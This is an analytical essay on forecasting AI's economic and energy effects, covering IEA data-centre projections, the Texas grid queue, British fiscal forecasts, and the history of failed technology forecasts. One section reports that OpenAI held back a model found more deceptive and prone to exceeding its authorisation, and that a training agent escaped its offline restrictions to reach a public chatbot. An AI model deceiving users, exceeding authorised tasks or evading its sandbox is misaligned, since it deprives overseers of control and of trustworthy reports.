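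The IEA relies on the industry for its main input. The research firm Omdia supplies the shipment projections, and Spencer and Singh acknowledge staff from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the reviewers of the April report, along with independent researchers and grid operators. The agency also uses satellites to check construction. The 93 large AI data centres it tracks had a potential capacity of 17 GW in September 2026, ten times as much as two years earlier, and would reach about 50 GW if companies finish them all.

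### The IEA's projections for 2030

The International Energy Agency's first widely quoted forecast covered a shorter period. In January 2024 it said that electricity use by data centres, AI and cryptocurrencies could more than double in three years (The Star, *Electricity demand at data centres seen doubling in three years*, 2024). They used about 460 TWh in 2022, so doubling meant about 920 TWh in 2026 (Open Legal Blog Archive, *The IEA Electricity 2024*, 2024).

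The IEA's projection that data centres and cryptocurrencies could double their electricity use between 2022 and 2026 now looks too high. Data centres without cryptocurrencies used 485 TWh in 2025, and another year of 17 percent growth would bring them to about 570 TWh. For the total to double, cryptocurrencies would have to use another 350 TWh, almost three times the roughly 130 TWh that the IEA's later figures imply they used in 2022. The agency had said only that consumption "could" double, so readers who took this as a prediction ended up with a poor forecast.

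Its projections for 2030 cover data centres alone and have barely changed.

| Published | Latest estimate of use | Central projection for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 415 TWh in 2024 | 945 TWh |
| April 2026 | 485 TWh in 2025 | 950 TWh |
| November 2026 | 17 percent growth in 2025 | 1,000 TWh |

The projection rose by only 6 percent between the first and last rows, while the largest companies planned to raise their capital spending by three quarters and developers asked for enormous new grid connections. Kauf attributes the stability to "real-world speed bumps", meaning shortages of chips, power equipment and grid connections that offset the growth in demand. Memory is the clearest example. Analysts estimate that factories can make enough high-bandwidth memory for at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year until 2027, roughly what the IEA's central case already assumes. A sudden jump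 in what AI can do would first raise prices and make companies run their existing chips harder, because it couldn't increase the memory supply by then.

The case for a higher number is that electricity use by AI data centres has been growing much faster than the projection assumes. It rose by 50 percent in 2025, while the April report projects growth of about 25 percent a year, which would slightly more than triple it by 2030, to around 465 TWh. Five more years of growth at 50 percent would bring it to over 1,100 TWh, more than the IEA projects for all data centres together. The central projection therefore requires the growth rate to halve almost immediately. The physical shortages make this plausible for the next two years, but they are a weaker reason to expect slower growth in 2029 or 2030, because suppliers are already building new factories.

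The IEA is much less certain about the years after 2030. In its 2025 report, it projected that data centres would use anywhere from about 700 TWh of electricity in 2035, if firms adopt AI slowly and construction is delayed, to over 1,700 TWh, if adoption is faster and suppliers keep up. In its April 2026 update, it said that use could exceed even the top of that range.

Berkeley Lab estimates that American data centres used 176 TWh in 2023 and will use between 325 and 580 TWh in 2028, which is growth of 13 to 27 percent a year. The IEA's central projection from 2025 implies about 425 TWh for the country in 2030. If Berkeley Lab's growth rates continued for two more years, its low case would reach about 415 TWh in 2030 and its high case over 900. A utility that uses the IEA's projection is therefore planning for roughly Berkeley Lab's low case.

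AI could also raise energy demand indirectly by making economies grow faster. Working with OECD economists, the IEA estimated AI's productivity gains task by task and found that faster growth would raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1 to 4 percent. The increase is small partly because the gains go mostly to services, which use little energy per dollar of output. The estimate also has the limits of the task-by-task method.

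### How Texas discounts its queue

Grid operators use connection requests to decide where to build power lines, since world totals don't help much with that. These requests greatly overstate demand because filing one costs much less than building. A developer who isn't sure which site will get power first has good reason to apply for several. In Texas, developers have filed requests for the same campus at several substations to keep their options open, according to Clean Power Press (2026), a small news site.

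To turn a queue into a forecast, the operator has to remove duplicates, judge how many of the remaining projects will go ahead, and estimate how much power each will draw. Suppose developers ask for 100 GW and a quarter of it duplicates other requests, which leaves 75 GW. If projects making up half of that have the land, money and equipment to go ahead, 37.5 GW remains. Data centres fill up gradually and often ask for a larger connection than they need at first, so suppose each draws 60 percent of its request. Demand then rises by 22.5 GW. It rises by about 11 GW if only a quarter of the distinct projects go ahead, and by about 34 GW if three quarters do. The completion rate is the hardest of these figures to estimate, because most of the requests are too recent to have a known outcome.

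The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs most of the state's grid, and its queue for large new users has grown more than sevenfold in under two years.

| Date | Requests from large users |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | 63 GW |
| April 2025 | 130 GW |
| December 2025 | 226 GW |
| August 2026 | 474 GW |

The December 2025 figure comes from Wang (2025), *Texas large load requests up 270% in 2025 on data center growth*. The last figure comes from Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), which puts the data centres' share at about 90 percent, or about 427 GW. That is more than three times the data centre capacity that the IEA expects the world to add by 2030. At 25 GW a year, the world's memory factories would take about 17 years to equip these data centres.

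ERCOT's own forecast is lower than the queue but far above past demand. ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* reports that a preliminary version from April 2026 put peak demand in 2032 at 368 GW, compared with a record of 85.5 GW, and that over 250 GW would come from large new users.

Very little of the queue is operating so far. lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an unsigned website that compiles ERCOT's slides, reports that by March 2026 ERCOT had approved 9.0 GW to switch on and had observed 3.9 GW operating. By the site's calculation, the operating capacity is 0.9 percent of the 439 GW queue. That is far too low to use as a completion rate, because developers made most of those requests within the past year and a data centre takes two to three years to build. By the site's figures, the queue in 2022 was about 38 GW. The capacity operating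 by March 2026 was about a tenth of that, and the approved capacity was about a quarter. This comparison is rough, because some of the approved projects may have joined the queue later.

Texas has tried to learn more from connection requests by setting stricter requirements. Senate Bill 6, a law of June 2025, requires users of 75 MW or more to disclose information about their projects and to cut their consumption when necessary, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). ERCOT also began to favour projects that were further along, according to Seyfarth, another law firm. Its old procedure suited a queue of 40 to 50 projects, but ERCOT received 225 new requests in 2025. Developers submitted projects totalling about 205 GW for Batch Zero, the first round of the new procedure, according to Bracewell (2026). That is less than half of the August queue but more than twice the state's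 record demand.

On 3 August 2026 Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the state's utility commission to audit every data centre in the queue before letting any more go forward, which his office called a pause on all pending requests until each project passed. ERCOT suspended the Batch Zero notices it had planned to send on 7 August. The Washington Examiner's *Abbott’s data center construction pause will take ‘several months’* reports that ERCOT told the commission the audit would cover 250 to 300 projects, most of them data centres, and that regulators expected the pause to last several months. The commission has since allowed ERCOT to keep processing projects during the audit, according to Pillsbury (2026).

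An audit could improve the forecast by revealing who owns each project and how far along it is, which would expose many duplicates. But ERCOT will also examine water plans, public subsidies and effects on local communities, so approval will depend on what Texas is willing to accept as well as what developers are ready to build. A drop in approvals during the pause wouldn't necessarily mean that demand for AI is falling. A project that fails because of its water supply may already have customers and chips, and its developer can take both to another state.

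## The institutions that forecasts hold fixed

Forecasts of AI's effects mostly assume that laws, firms and labour markets will keep working much as they do now, so they make little allowance for decisions like the Texas pause. Some forecasters are legally required to assume that current policy will continue. Others hold an institution constant because their model can't easily vary it, or because they have studied the evidence and expect little change. Only assumptions of this last kind are predictions, but forecasters seldom identify them in published projections.

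| Held fixed | Usual assumption | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tax law | Present rules continue | Legal duty for the OBR, plus judgement over the long term |
| Legal status of AI systems | AI is property, and a person or firm answers for what it does | Follows from assuming current law, though few forecasters mention it |
| Occupations | Today's list of occupations, with slowly changing shares | Convenience for the list, judgement for the shares |
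| Organisation of firms | Staff do their present tasks faster | Convenience |
| Labour's share of income | Roughly constant | Convenience in many models, considered judgement at the OBR |
| Capacity of government | Public services work much as they do now | Judgement for health care, mostly convenience elsewhere |

### What the law requires

*Part 1 Budget responsibility*, the part of a 2011 British law that governs the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), requires the OBR to take account of the government's policies and forbids it to consider the effects of any alternative policy. The OBR also takes no view on whether ministers will change course. Its job is to assess the implications of stated policy, according to *Do you assess whether the government's policies are sensible*, a page on its website. The official Dutch forecaster, the CPB, does assess opposition parties' plans, as the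 OBR notes in *Are you allowed to scrutinise and certify opposition party manifesto policies*.

The British rule is reasonable because legislators need a fixed baseline to measure what a proposal would cost, and an official forecaster that predicted tax rises would be taking a political side. But the more AI changes the economy, the more likely governments are to respond with new laws, which makes a projection that assumes current policy a worse guide to the future. The OBR acknowledges that future governments would almost certainly act before public debt could follow most of the paths in its scenarios.

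The legal duty covers only government policy. The same law gives the OBR complete discretion over the rest of its work and stops the Treasury from dictating its methods. The OBR can therefore choose whether to hold unemployment, the mix of occupations or labour's share of income constant.

Even "unchanged policy" is open to interpretation in a 50-year forecast. By default, British law raises income tax thresholds in line with prices. The OBR's baseline instead raises them in line with average earnings after 2030–31, because earnings grow faster than prices and the legal default would push most workers into higher tax bands. Under the default, a full-time worker on the minimum wage would be paying the 40 percent rate by the late 2060s. Government receipts in 2075–76 would be 47 percent of GDP rather than 41 percent, before allowing for people working less in response to higher taxes. If AI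 made earnings grow faster, the gap would be wider.

Forecasts rarely state what they assume about the legal status of AI systems, but it affects both tax revenue and firms' savings. Under current law an AI system belongs to someone, and whatever it earns is the owner's profit. If software replaces a British accountant, the government loses the income tax and social security contributions on a salary and taxes a profit instead. Where liability law requires a person to sign off every audit or prescription, a firm can't save the whole cost of the task, however good the AI is.

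Government productivity matters as much to the budget as the tax base does. The OBR expects British health spending to rise from 8 percent of GDP in 2030–31 to 13 percent in 2075–76, partly because it assumes that productivity will grow more slowly in health care than in the rest of the economy. Without that and similar cost pressures, spending would reach only about 9 percent. The difference, roughly 4 percent of GDP, is about as large as the revenue that the OBR thinks Britain would lose if AI halved the share of GDP paid in wages. A forecast that assumes AI will erode the tax base but can't make hospitals more productive will therefore show much worse public finances than one that allows for both effects.

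### Labour's share and the tax base

Suppose a government taxes labour income at 25 percent and capital income at 15 percent. When labour receives 60 percent of GDP, revenue is 0.25 × 60 + 0.15 × 40 = 21 percent of GDP. If labour's share falls to 50 percent, revenue falls to 0.25 × 50 + 0.15 × 50 = 20 percent. To raise the same sum as before, the government needs GDP to be 21/20 of its old level, or 5 percent higher. In general,

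*revenue as a share of GDP = capital tax rate + (labour tax rate − capital tax rate) × labour's share*

so the loss depends on the gap between the two rates as much as on the fall in labour's share. With equal rates, the government would lose nothing.

The budget can recover while workers are still much worse off. If GDP rises by 5 percent in this example, revenue returns to its starting level, but total labour income is still 12.5 percent lower than at the start. GDP would have to rise by 20 percent for labour income to recover, and revenue would then be 14 percent higher than at the start. So a finance ministry can't tell from its tax receipts alone whether workers are sharing in the gains.

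In its July 2026 report, the OBR worked through a more extreme case in which wages and salaries fall from 40 percent of British GDP in 2030–31 to 20 percent in 2075–76, and profits rise by the same amount. (These figures leave out employers' social contributions and the income of the self-employed, which bring labour's full share to about 55 percent.) The average effective tax rate is 46 percent on wages and 27 percent on profits, so shifting 20 percent of GDP from wages to profits reduces revenue by about 0.19 × 20 = 3.8 percent of GDP. Tax falls from about 38 percent of GDP to just under 35 percent.

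By the same reasoning, GDP would have to be about 11 percent higher to raise the same sum, which is only about 0.23 percentage points of extra growth a year over 45 years. The OBR's central estimate is that AI will add 0.2 points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. If that gain continued until 2075–76, it would almost make up the lost revenue, but if it stopped after ten years, it would make up less than a fifth.

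The OBR held GDP constant in this scenario to isolate the effect of the labour share, but such a large fall would probably come with faster growth. In a review of economic models of AI, Trammell and Korinek find that when AI lets capital replace labour more easily, growth typically speeds up as labour's share falls. The scenario is therefore better read as one part of a calculation than as a likely future.

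Faster growth helps the budget only if spending doesn't grow with it. The OBR finds that raising annual TFP growth by 0.3 points would leave public debt lower by about 120 percent of GDP in 2075–76 if much of public spending doesn't rise with GDP. If non-interest spending stays constant as a share of GDP, as it broadly has over the past 50 years, debt is only slightly lower than in the baseline. In that case, a government that loses 3.8 points of revenue has to raise tax rates or cut services, however fast the economy grows.

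The OBR gives reasons for keeping the labour share constant in its baseline. The share has been broadly stable since the mid-1980s, through the spread of computers and the internet. It falls when AI replaces workers, rises when AI creates new work for people, and could move either way when AI makes existing workers more productive. The OBR estimates that over ten years AI could replace the work of about 10 percent of the British labour force and complement that of another 30 percent. These reasons make a stable share a sensible central assumption for a decade. The assumption is much weaker over 50 years, because the share's stability while computers and the internet spread is little evidence that it will stay stable as AI does.

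The OBR spreads the fall over 45 years, which would give governments time to redesign the tax system over several elections. If AI instead cut the wage share by 10 points in five years, the revenue loss at the same tax rates would be 1.9 percent of GDP. That is about two thirds of the improvement the British government plans to make in its budget balance before interest between 2025–26 and 2030–31.

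### The case for continuity

The best-known argument for expecting institutions to change slowly comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They expect AI's effects to unfold over decades, even if its capabilities keep improving quickly. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they also call "normal", so the term does not imply that the effects will be small.

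*AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan from a World Bank conference, divides the path from invention to impact into four stages. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use those products, and organisations, laws and norms adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit. For example, a model that passes the bar exam may still be too unreliable to sell to law firms, and even once a product is reliable, clients and courts still have to accept it.

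A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), argues that many of these limits lie outside the AI system, so a better model can't remove them. Its example is air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though the problems this causes are obvious. It also argues that AI often speeds up the parts of a job that earlier software had already made quick, while regulation or other outside constraints keep the real bottlenecks in place.

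The classic precedent is the electrification of factories, which Paul David used in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) when he sought to explain why rapid innovation in electronics had not yet raised measured productivity. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. At first many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which gained them little. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

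This redesign took decades. The light bulb dates from 1879, but around 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer and ChatGPT*. By the early 1920s they supplied a little over half. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright find that productivity growth in American manufacturing sped up markedly after the First World War, and attribute this to the new kind of factory built around the electric motor. An economist measuring the effect of electricity in 1900 would have found very little, and would have been badly wrong to assume it would stay small.

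By the crudest measure, AI is spreading faster than the electric motor did. Electric motors' share of the work rose from 5 percent in 1900 to 50 percent in 1921, which gives a logistic curve with a speed of about 0.14, compared with 0.54 to 0.63 for the curves fitted earlier to American firms' use of AI. The comparison makes AI look better than it should, because the survey counts a firm as a user if it uses AI for anything, whereas the electricity figures measure how much of the work the motors did. An accountancy firm doesn't have to scrap shafts and belts to adopt AI, but its fee structures, approval chains and staff whose careers depend on the present arrangement may still slow the change.

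A single precedent is also a weak basis for a forecast. The economist Paul Krugman calls electrification a good example but thinks two other episodes deserve equal weight. Productivity boomed after the Second World War without any radical new technology, and the boom that computers produced in the 1990s and 2000s faded disappointingly early. The computer boom shows that a payoff can arrive and then stop, whereas relying on electrification alone encourages forecasters to assume that a large payoff is coming and only its date is uncertain.

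### The case for faster change

New firms can design their work around AI from the start without waiting for old firms to reorganise, just as a manufacturer building a factory in 1920 could leave out the overhead shafts. David's history partly supports this argument, because industries that were expanding and building new plants could electrify sooner than those whose old plants still worked. AI start-ups also need far less construction than factories did.

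The effect on the economy depends on how fast the new firms take customers from the old. If they start with 2 percent of a market and double their share every year, they have 64 percent after five years, but if their share doubles every three years, they have only about 6 percent. Software companies can grow at the faster rate. A new insurer or clinic grows at a rate much closer to the slower one, because it has to obtain licences, raise capital and earn people's trust.

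Forecasters who expect a short lag argue that AI might also do the work of adoption. Much of what delays a firm is ordinary labour, such as cleaning up data, connecting old software and rewriting procedures, and people currently do a lot of it. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide describes OpenAI engineers who work with customers such as John Deere, and directly with farmers, to fit AI into their operations. If AI could do those engineers' work, every customer could get the same help.

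How much this would help depends on how much of the delay is work and how much is waiting for approval. Suppose an insurer needs ten years to reorganise, six for the work and four for approval from regulators, unions and customers. AI that makes the work ten times as fast cuts the total to 4.6 years, and making it a hundred times as fast cuts the total only to about 4.1. Both sides are therefore partly right, because AI could halve the delay, but further improvements in AI would hardly shorten it unless people also gave their approval faster.

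Competition may speed up their approval. A firm whose rivals have halved their costs can't spend ten years consulting its departments, and a government may loosen a rule if its industries are losing customers abroad. But there is little competition in areas such as air traffic control and tax collection. Competition can also lead to adoption without much gain in output. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in law and scientific research, AI can set off an arms race. If opposing law firms both use AI to write longer briefs, neither client is better off.

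Some critics think that the normal-technology argument fails if AI can greatly improve itself. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, treats self-improvement as a central point of disagreement. The guide says that the obstacles outside AI systems would remain, but it acknowledges that its thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement is achieved, and that it would then probably be entirely wrong. Planners who accept the argument for continuity therefore also need a plan in case it fails. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply published a year after the original essay, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may explain its readership but is not evidence against its thesis.

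*AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) criticises the opposite tendency of treating AGI as a solvent that will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress. This criticism also applies to the argument from new firms. A start-up that wants to displace an established bank can avoid the old bank's organisation, but it still needs courts to enforce its contracts and a regulator to license it.

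### What the record of 2025 and 2026 supports

Evidence on how deeply people use AI mostly favours continuity. Narayanan notes that about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. He estimates that this raises labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percent, assuming AI makes those hours about a quarter more productive. McKinsey's 2026 finding that profits have not risen with adoption is consistent with this.

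Organisation seems to matter more for AI than for some other technologies. Poquiz and Nguyen (2026), in *Why AI is not just 'plug and play' for businesses*, report that British firms with stronger management practices are more likely to adopt AI, but not more likely to adopt robotics or specialised software. This supports the view that firms need to be well run before they can use AI, although well-managed firms may simply notice useful tools sooner. Because the finding is about adoption, it doesn't show how much a badly run firm would gain from buying the same software.

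One figure used as evidence for continuity turned out to depend on a single design choice. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. The guide itself reports that use rose dramatically after GPT-5 began to switch models automatically. Users had not changed their habits or received training. They had previously needed to choose a thinking model from a menu, and OpenAI removed that barrier in one release. Forecasters who count low usage as evidence of deep institutional resistance should check whether a product team could remove the obstacle.

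The evidence for faster change is mostly about demand. AI developers' revenue grew fivefold in a year, Anthropic underestimated how much computing power its customers would want, and adoption by American firms seems to have accelerated in 2024. None of these figures distinguishes new firms from old ones or measures whether companies have reorganised. The most useful missing evidence is a comparison of output per worker between firms founded since 2023 and older firms in the same industry. If the new firms were several times as productive and were quickly gaining customers, the electrification precedent would be much less reassuring.

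In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) proposes a test based on how fast institutions adapt to AI. If labour markets, schools and law adapt within years, the change is continuous with past technology, and if AI overwhelms them within months, a break is more likely. Labour-market data so far fit the first description. But the test can only confirm a break after it has begun, so planners who wait for schools and courts to be overwhelmed will have lost the time when planning would have helped.

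Institutional continuity is a reasonable central assumption for the next few years, especially in regulated industries and public services. It is less safe for software and online services, where new firms can enter easily and developers can change how millions of people use AI overnight. Holding firms' organisation constant is hard to justify in a 40-year projection, because even electrification, the main historical argument for delay, eventually led to a complete redesign of the factory.

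### Abrupt restraint

Institutions can stop deployment suddenly, though both sides of this debate tend to picture them as slowing it gradually. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had shown the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond the tasks it was authorised to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done.

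The decision followed a broader halt. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training, which was supposed to work offline, got around its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The agent was a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring software raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. The company then suspended training, evaluation and the use of external tools for its most capable models until it had added further precautions.

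A forecaster could have predicted GPT-6.1 Astra's capabilities perfectly and still been wrong about its deployment, because the reason for holding it back was closely tied to its main selling point. OpenAI designed the model to finish complex tasks with little human help, and Mint reports that the company had to choose between making it more persistent and ensuring it did nothing unauthorised. The systems best suited to doing the work of adoption themselves may therefore be the ones developers are most reluctant to release.

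Shelving one model probably has little effect on a ten-year forecast, because customers can keep using the models already on sale and most firms do not yet use them fully. A longer and wider halt would matter more, and how much depends on which adoption curve is right. The two curves fitted earlier to American data reach 28 and 58 percent of firms in September 2030. If a general halt froze adoption for one year and adoption then resumed at its old pace, those figures would fall to about 26 and 46 percent. A halt lowers a forecast of rapid adoption most, because it removes a year of steep growth.

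Forecasters have few cases to use in estimating how often such stops will occur. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls the shelving a rare example of a major developer holding back a model for safety reasons, and cites the *Wall Street Journal*'s view that misbehaving agents could slow the industry's progress. If more autonomous models cause more incidents, past frequency would be a poor guide. Governments can also impose stops, as Texas did with its data centres, and a company has even less control over when those end.

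How much a stop reduces deployment depends on whether developers act alone or together. If only OpenAI holds back a model, its customers can buy from a rival, and the main effect may be on which company earns the revenue. Customers don't have that option if several leading developers or their governments stop at once. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both called for slower development in September 2026, so a forecaster who treats each company's decisions as independent will underestimate the chance that they slow down together.

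## How past planners fared when technology trends changed

Many forecasts of earlier technologies have passed their target dates, so we can see how wrong they were and why. The table lists five of these forecasts. Mobile phones and solar power grew far faster than planners expected, while American energy use, nuclear power and self-driving cars fell well short of forecasts. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was the US agency that promoted and regulated nuclear power until the mid-1970s. An exajoule (EJ) is about 278 TWh.

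| Forecaster | Method | Forecast | Outcome | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, for AT&T, about 1980 | Unknown | 900,000 US mobile subscribers in 2000 | 109 million | Phones would stay bulky and expensive |
| IEA, 2000 | Scenario with existing policies | 18 GW of solar capacity worldwide in 2020 | Over 700 GW | Yearly installations would grow little |
| US government, 1972 | Trend extrapolation | 201 EJ of US energy use in 2000 | 103 EJ | Energy use would keep pace with GDP |
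| AEC, 1974 | Demand growth and an assumed nuclear share | At least 850 GW of US nuclear capacity in 2000 | About 98 GW | Demand would keep growing fast and reactors would get cheaper |
| Ford, 2016 | The company's development plan | Driverless cars in a commercial ride service in 2021 | No such service | Five years would be enough to solve the remaining technical problems |

Small annual errors can compound into large ones over long periods. The phone forecast was too low by about 27 percent a year. The energy forecast was too high by only 2.4 percent a year, but after 28 years the forecast total was about twice the actual one.

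### Mobile phones

The McKinsey forecast is known only from retellings, which differ on its date and the market it covered. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* dates it to 1980 and says it concerned American subscribers. The newsletter *So What?* places it in the early 1980s, says it covered the world market, and lists the reasons McKinsey supposedly gave: heavy handsets, poor batteries, patchy coverage and high prices. These were all real problems in 1980, but it was a mistake to expect them to last.

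If the American version is right, the forecast failed long before 2000. The US had around 1 million cellular subscribers in 1986, according to a 1994 book in Elon University's collection of old predictions, and 7.5 million by 1991, according to the consultancy Arthur D. Little (1992).

Motorola's 1980 projection is better documented. Time's *In 1980 Motorola had no idea where the phone market would be* reproduces the company's forecast of 207,399 phones in ten American markets in 2000, though it's unclear whether this meant sales or subscribers. Even if those markets had only a tenth of the country's 109 million mobile phone users, the forecast would still have been about 50 times too low.

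Single stories like these are weak evidence about forecasters in general. In *Forecasting the mobile communications market* (1996), Kelly, an analyst at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), collected forecasts that the trade press had published in 1991 and 1992 and compared them with what had happened by 1995.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| BIS Strategic Decisions | 1.9 million users of GSM, a digital standard, in Europe by 1995 | Over 7 million by mid-1995 |
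| EMCI, ETCO and PA Consulting | 11.5, 16 and 20 million cellular subscribers in Europe by 2000 | Over 19 million by mid-1995 |
| Motorola | 100 million subscribers worldwide by 2000 | Probably over 75 million by the end of 1995 |
| Economic Services | Market growth of 15 percent a year | 48.8 percent a year from 1991 to 1995 |

The mobile phone industry again underestimated its growth in 1995, when five organisations published new forecasts of worldwide subscribers in 2000. The forecasts ranged from Motorola's 200 million to Ericsson's 350 million. Gregson (1999) reported in *Powerful Global Players to Dominate New Millennium* that there were already about 315 million subscribers by the end of 1998. That was more than four of the five had forecast for 2000, and Ericsson's figure, only 11 percent higher, was about to be passed. Motorola and Ericsson sold phones and had reason to talk the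 market up, so a forecaster's commercial interest doesn't guarantee that the forecast will be too high.

Kelly blames part of the error on the S-shaped (logistic) curve, on which the percentage growth rate can only fall as the market fills. But from early 1993, mobile growth sped up again almost everywhere. In some countries, the switch to digital networks or the release of more radio spectrum caused this. In others, new competitors and lower prices brought in households as well as travelling professionals.

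Deregulation can make a forecast wrong by years, as it did for mobile phones in Japan. Arthur D. Little had reported that Japan was expected to have 8 million subscribers by 2000. The government deregulated handset sales in April 1994, new operators entered in 1995, and the country passed 8 million subscribers by the end of that year, five years earlier than expected.

### Solar power

In 2000 the IEA expected the world to have 18 GW of solar panels by 2020, according to an article reposted by Energy Bulletin. The actual figure was about 40 times that. The agency kept underestimating solar in later editions of its *World Energy Outlook*, which is harder to excuse than a single bad 20-year forecast.

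In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, Koomey uses a well-known chart by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra to describe how the International Energy Agency forecast solar installations. In each edition, the agency raised its starting point to match the latest installations and then held yearly installations roughly constant. If installations are actually growing by 30 percent a year, this method underestimates the total built over the next ten years by a factor of about 5.5. Updating the starting point does not correct the assumption that causes the error, which is that yearly installations will stay roughly constant.

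Some editions of the IEA's forecast even had annual solar installations falling. In the main scenario of the 2015 edition, they stayed below their 2013 level until at least 2035, according to pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*. Three years later, the IEA expected a steady decline to 90 GW a year by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018).

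The IEA responds that its scenarios show where a given set of policies would lead and are not predictions. This is partly fair, since the agency can't be faulted for failing to foresee a subsidy that no government had announced. pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) quotes the agency's description of the *Outlook* as "energy-market analysis and projections", which fits this defence.

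But if a subsidy stays the same while solar panels get cheaper, more people will buy them, so a forecast of flat installations needs an assumption about costs or demand as well as unchanged policy. Policy surprises should also have made some forecasts too high, since governments sometimes cut support for solar power.

The defence doesn't apply to the IEA's separate reports on renewables, which do contain forecasts. Gabbatiss (2022), in *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision*, calculated that the agency's December 2022 forecast for growth in renewable power was 76 percent higher than its forecast two years earlier. The IEA attributed the latest revision largely to new policies after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which is plausible for that year but can't explain two decades of errors.

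Like the IEA's solar forecasts, its projection for AI data centres assumes an early slowdown, though a milder one. The solar record is a reason to examine that assumption closely, but not to raise the projection automatically, because what the agency said about data centres in 2024 now looks too high.

### Energy demand

American energy use had grown in step with GDP for decades before the Arab oil embargo of 1973. The last official forecast before the embargo, by Dupree and West, projected that this growth would continue at 3.6 percent a year. Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), in *What Can History Teach Us*, found that the forecast overestimated energy use in 2000 by nearly a factor of two. Growth of about 1.2 percent a year would have been right.

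The 1973 oil embargo and a second oil shock in 1979 made energy expensive, and Americans learned to use it more efficiently. Forecasters had treated the link between energy use and economic output as fixed. Better information about prices wouldn't have prevented this error. Hudson and Jorgenson's 1979 forecast for 2000 got energy prices about right but still overestimated consumption by more than 60 percent, because their model allowed too little for changes in technology.

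Errors can also multiply when planners combine forecasts of several trends. Chauncey Starr, an engineer, expected power stations to take 50 percent of the country's energy by 2000, but the actual share was 33 percent. A planner who applied his share to the official forecast of total energy use would have expected power stations to need about 100 EJ, three times what they used.

Utilities based their plans on such figures. In 1972 they overestimated by 60 percent how much generating capacity they would build in the first half of the 1980s. Even a 1977 forecast, made four years after the oil embargo, put the country's 1982 capacity about 75 GW above the actual 580 GW.

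California's energy commission forecast electricity demand more accurately by counting air conditioners. By the late 1970s nearly every household in the Sacramento valley had one, so the commission concluded that air conditioning would add little more demand. It correctly predicted that growth in electricity use would slow. The analysis also informed efficiency laws that lowered demand further, so the forecast was accurate partly because it influenced policy.

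### Nuclear power

Forecasts of nuclear capacity rose much too high as orders poured in, then fell slowly as utilities cancelled them. Resources' *Atomic power plants* (1967) noted that the top of each Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) forecast range tended to become the bottom of the next. The AEC's successor, the Energy Research and Development Administration, cut its forecasts in 1975, according to a later account by Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In 1979 the GAO, Congress's audit agency, worked out what would happen if the government's expectations from before that year's Three Mile Island accident still held.

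| Forecast | Capacity in 1980 | Capacity in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| AEC, 1962 | 40 GW | |
| AEC, May 1967 | 120–170 GW | |
| AEC, 1972 | | 825–1,500 GW |
| AEC, 1974 (low figure) | | 850 GW |
| ERDA, 1975 (low figure) | | 625 GW |
| GAO scenario, 1979 | | 340 GW |
| Actual | About 52 GW | About 98 GW |

The US Atomic Energy Commission forecast 1980 nuclear capacity more accurately in 1962 than in 1967. Its 1962 forecast was about a quarter too low. By 1967 it had far more information, but its forecast was nearly three times the actual figure because it mistook a rush of reactor orders for the start of a lasting trend.

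Utilities risked money on nuclear power, ordering an average of 23 reactors a year between 1965 and 1973. By September 1974, as expected demand disappeared, they had deferred 70 reactors and cancelled nine (Davis 2019, *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*). At the end of that year, the United States had 232 GW of nuclear capacity operating, under construction or on order. Only about 42 percent of that amount was running in 2000.

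Orders for chips and transformers could be wrong in the same way, because a whole industry can believe the same forecast. But reactors took much longer to build than data centres do, so demand has less time to change before a data centre opens. The comparison is therefore most relevant to plans for the 2030s.

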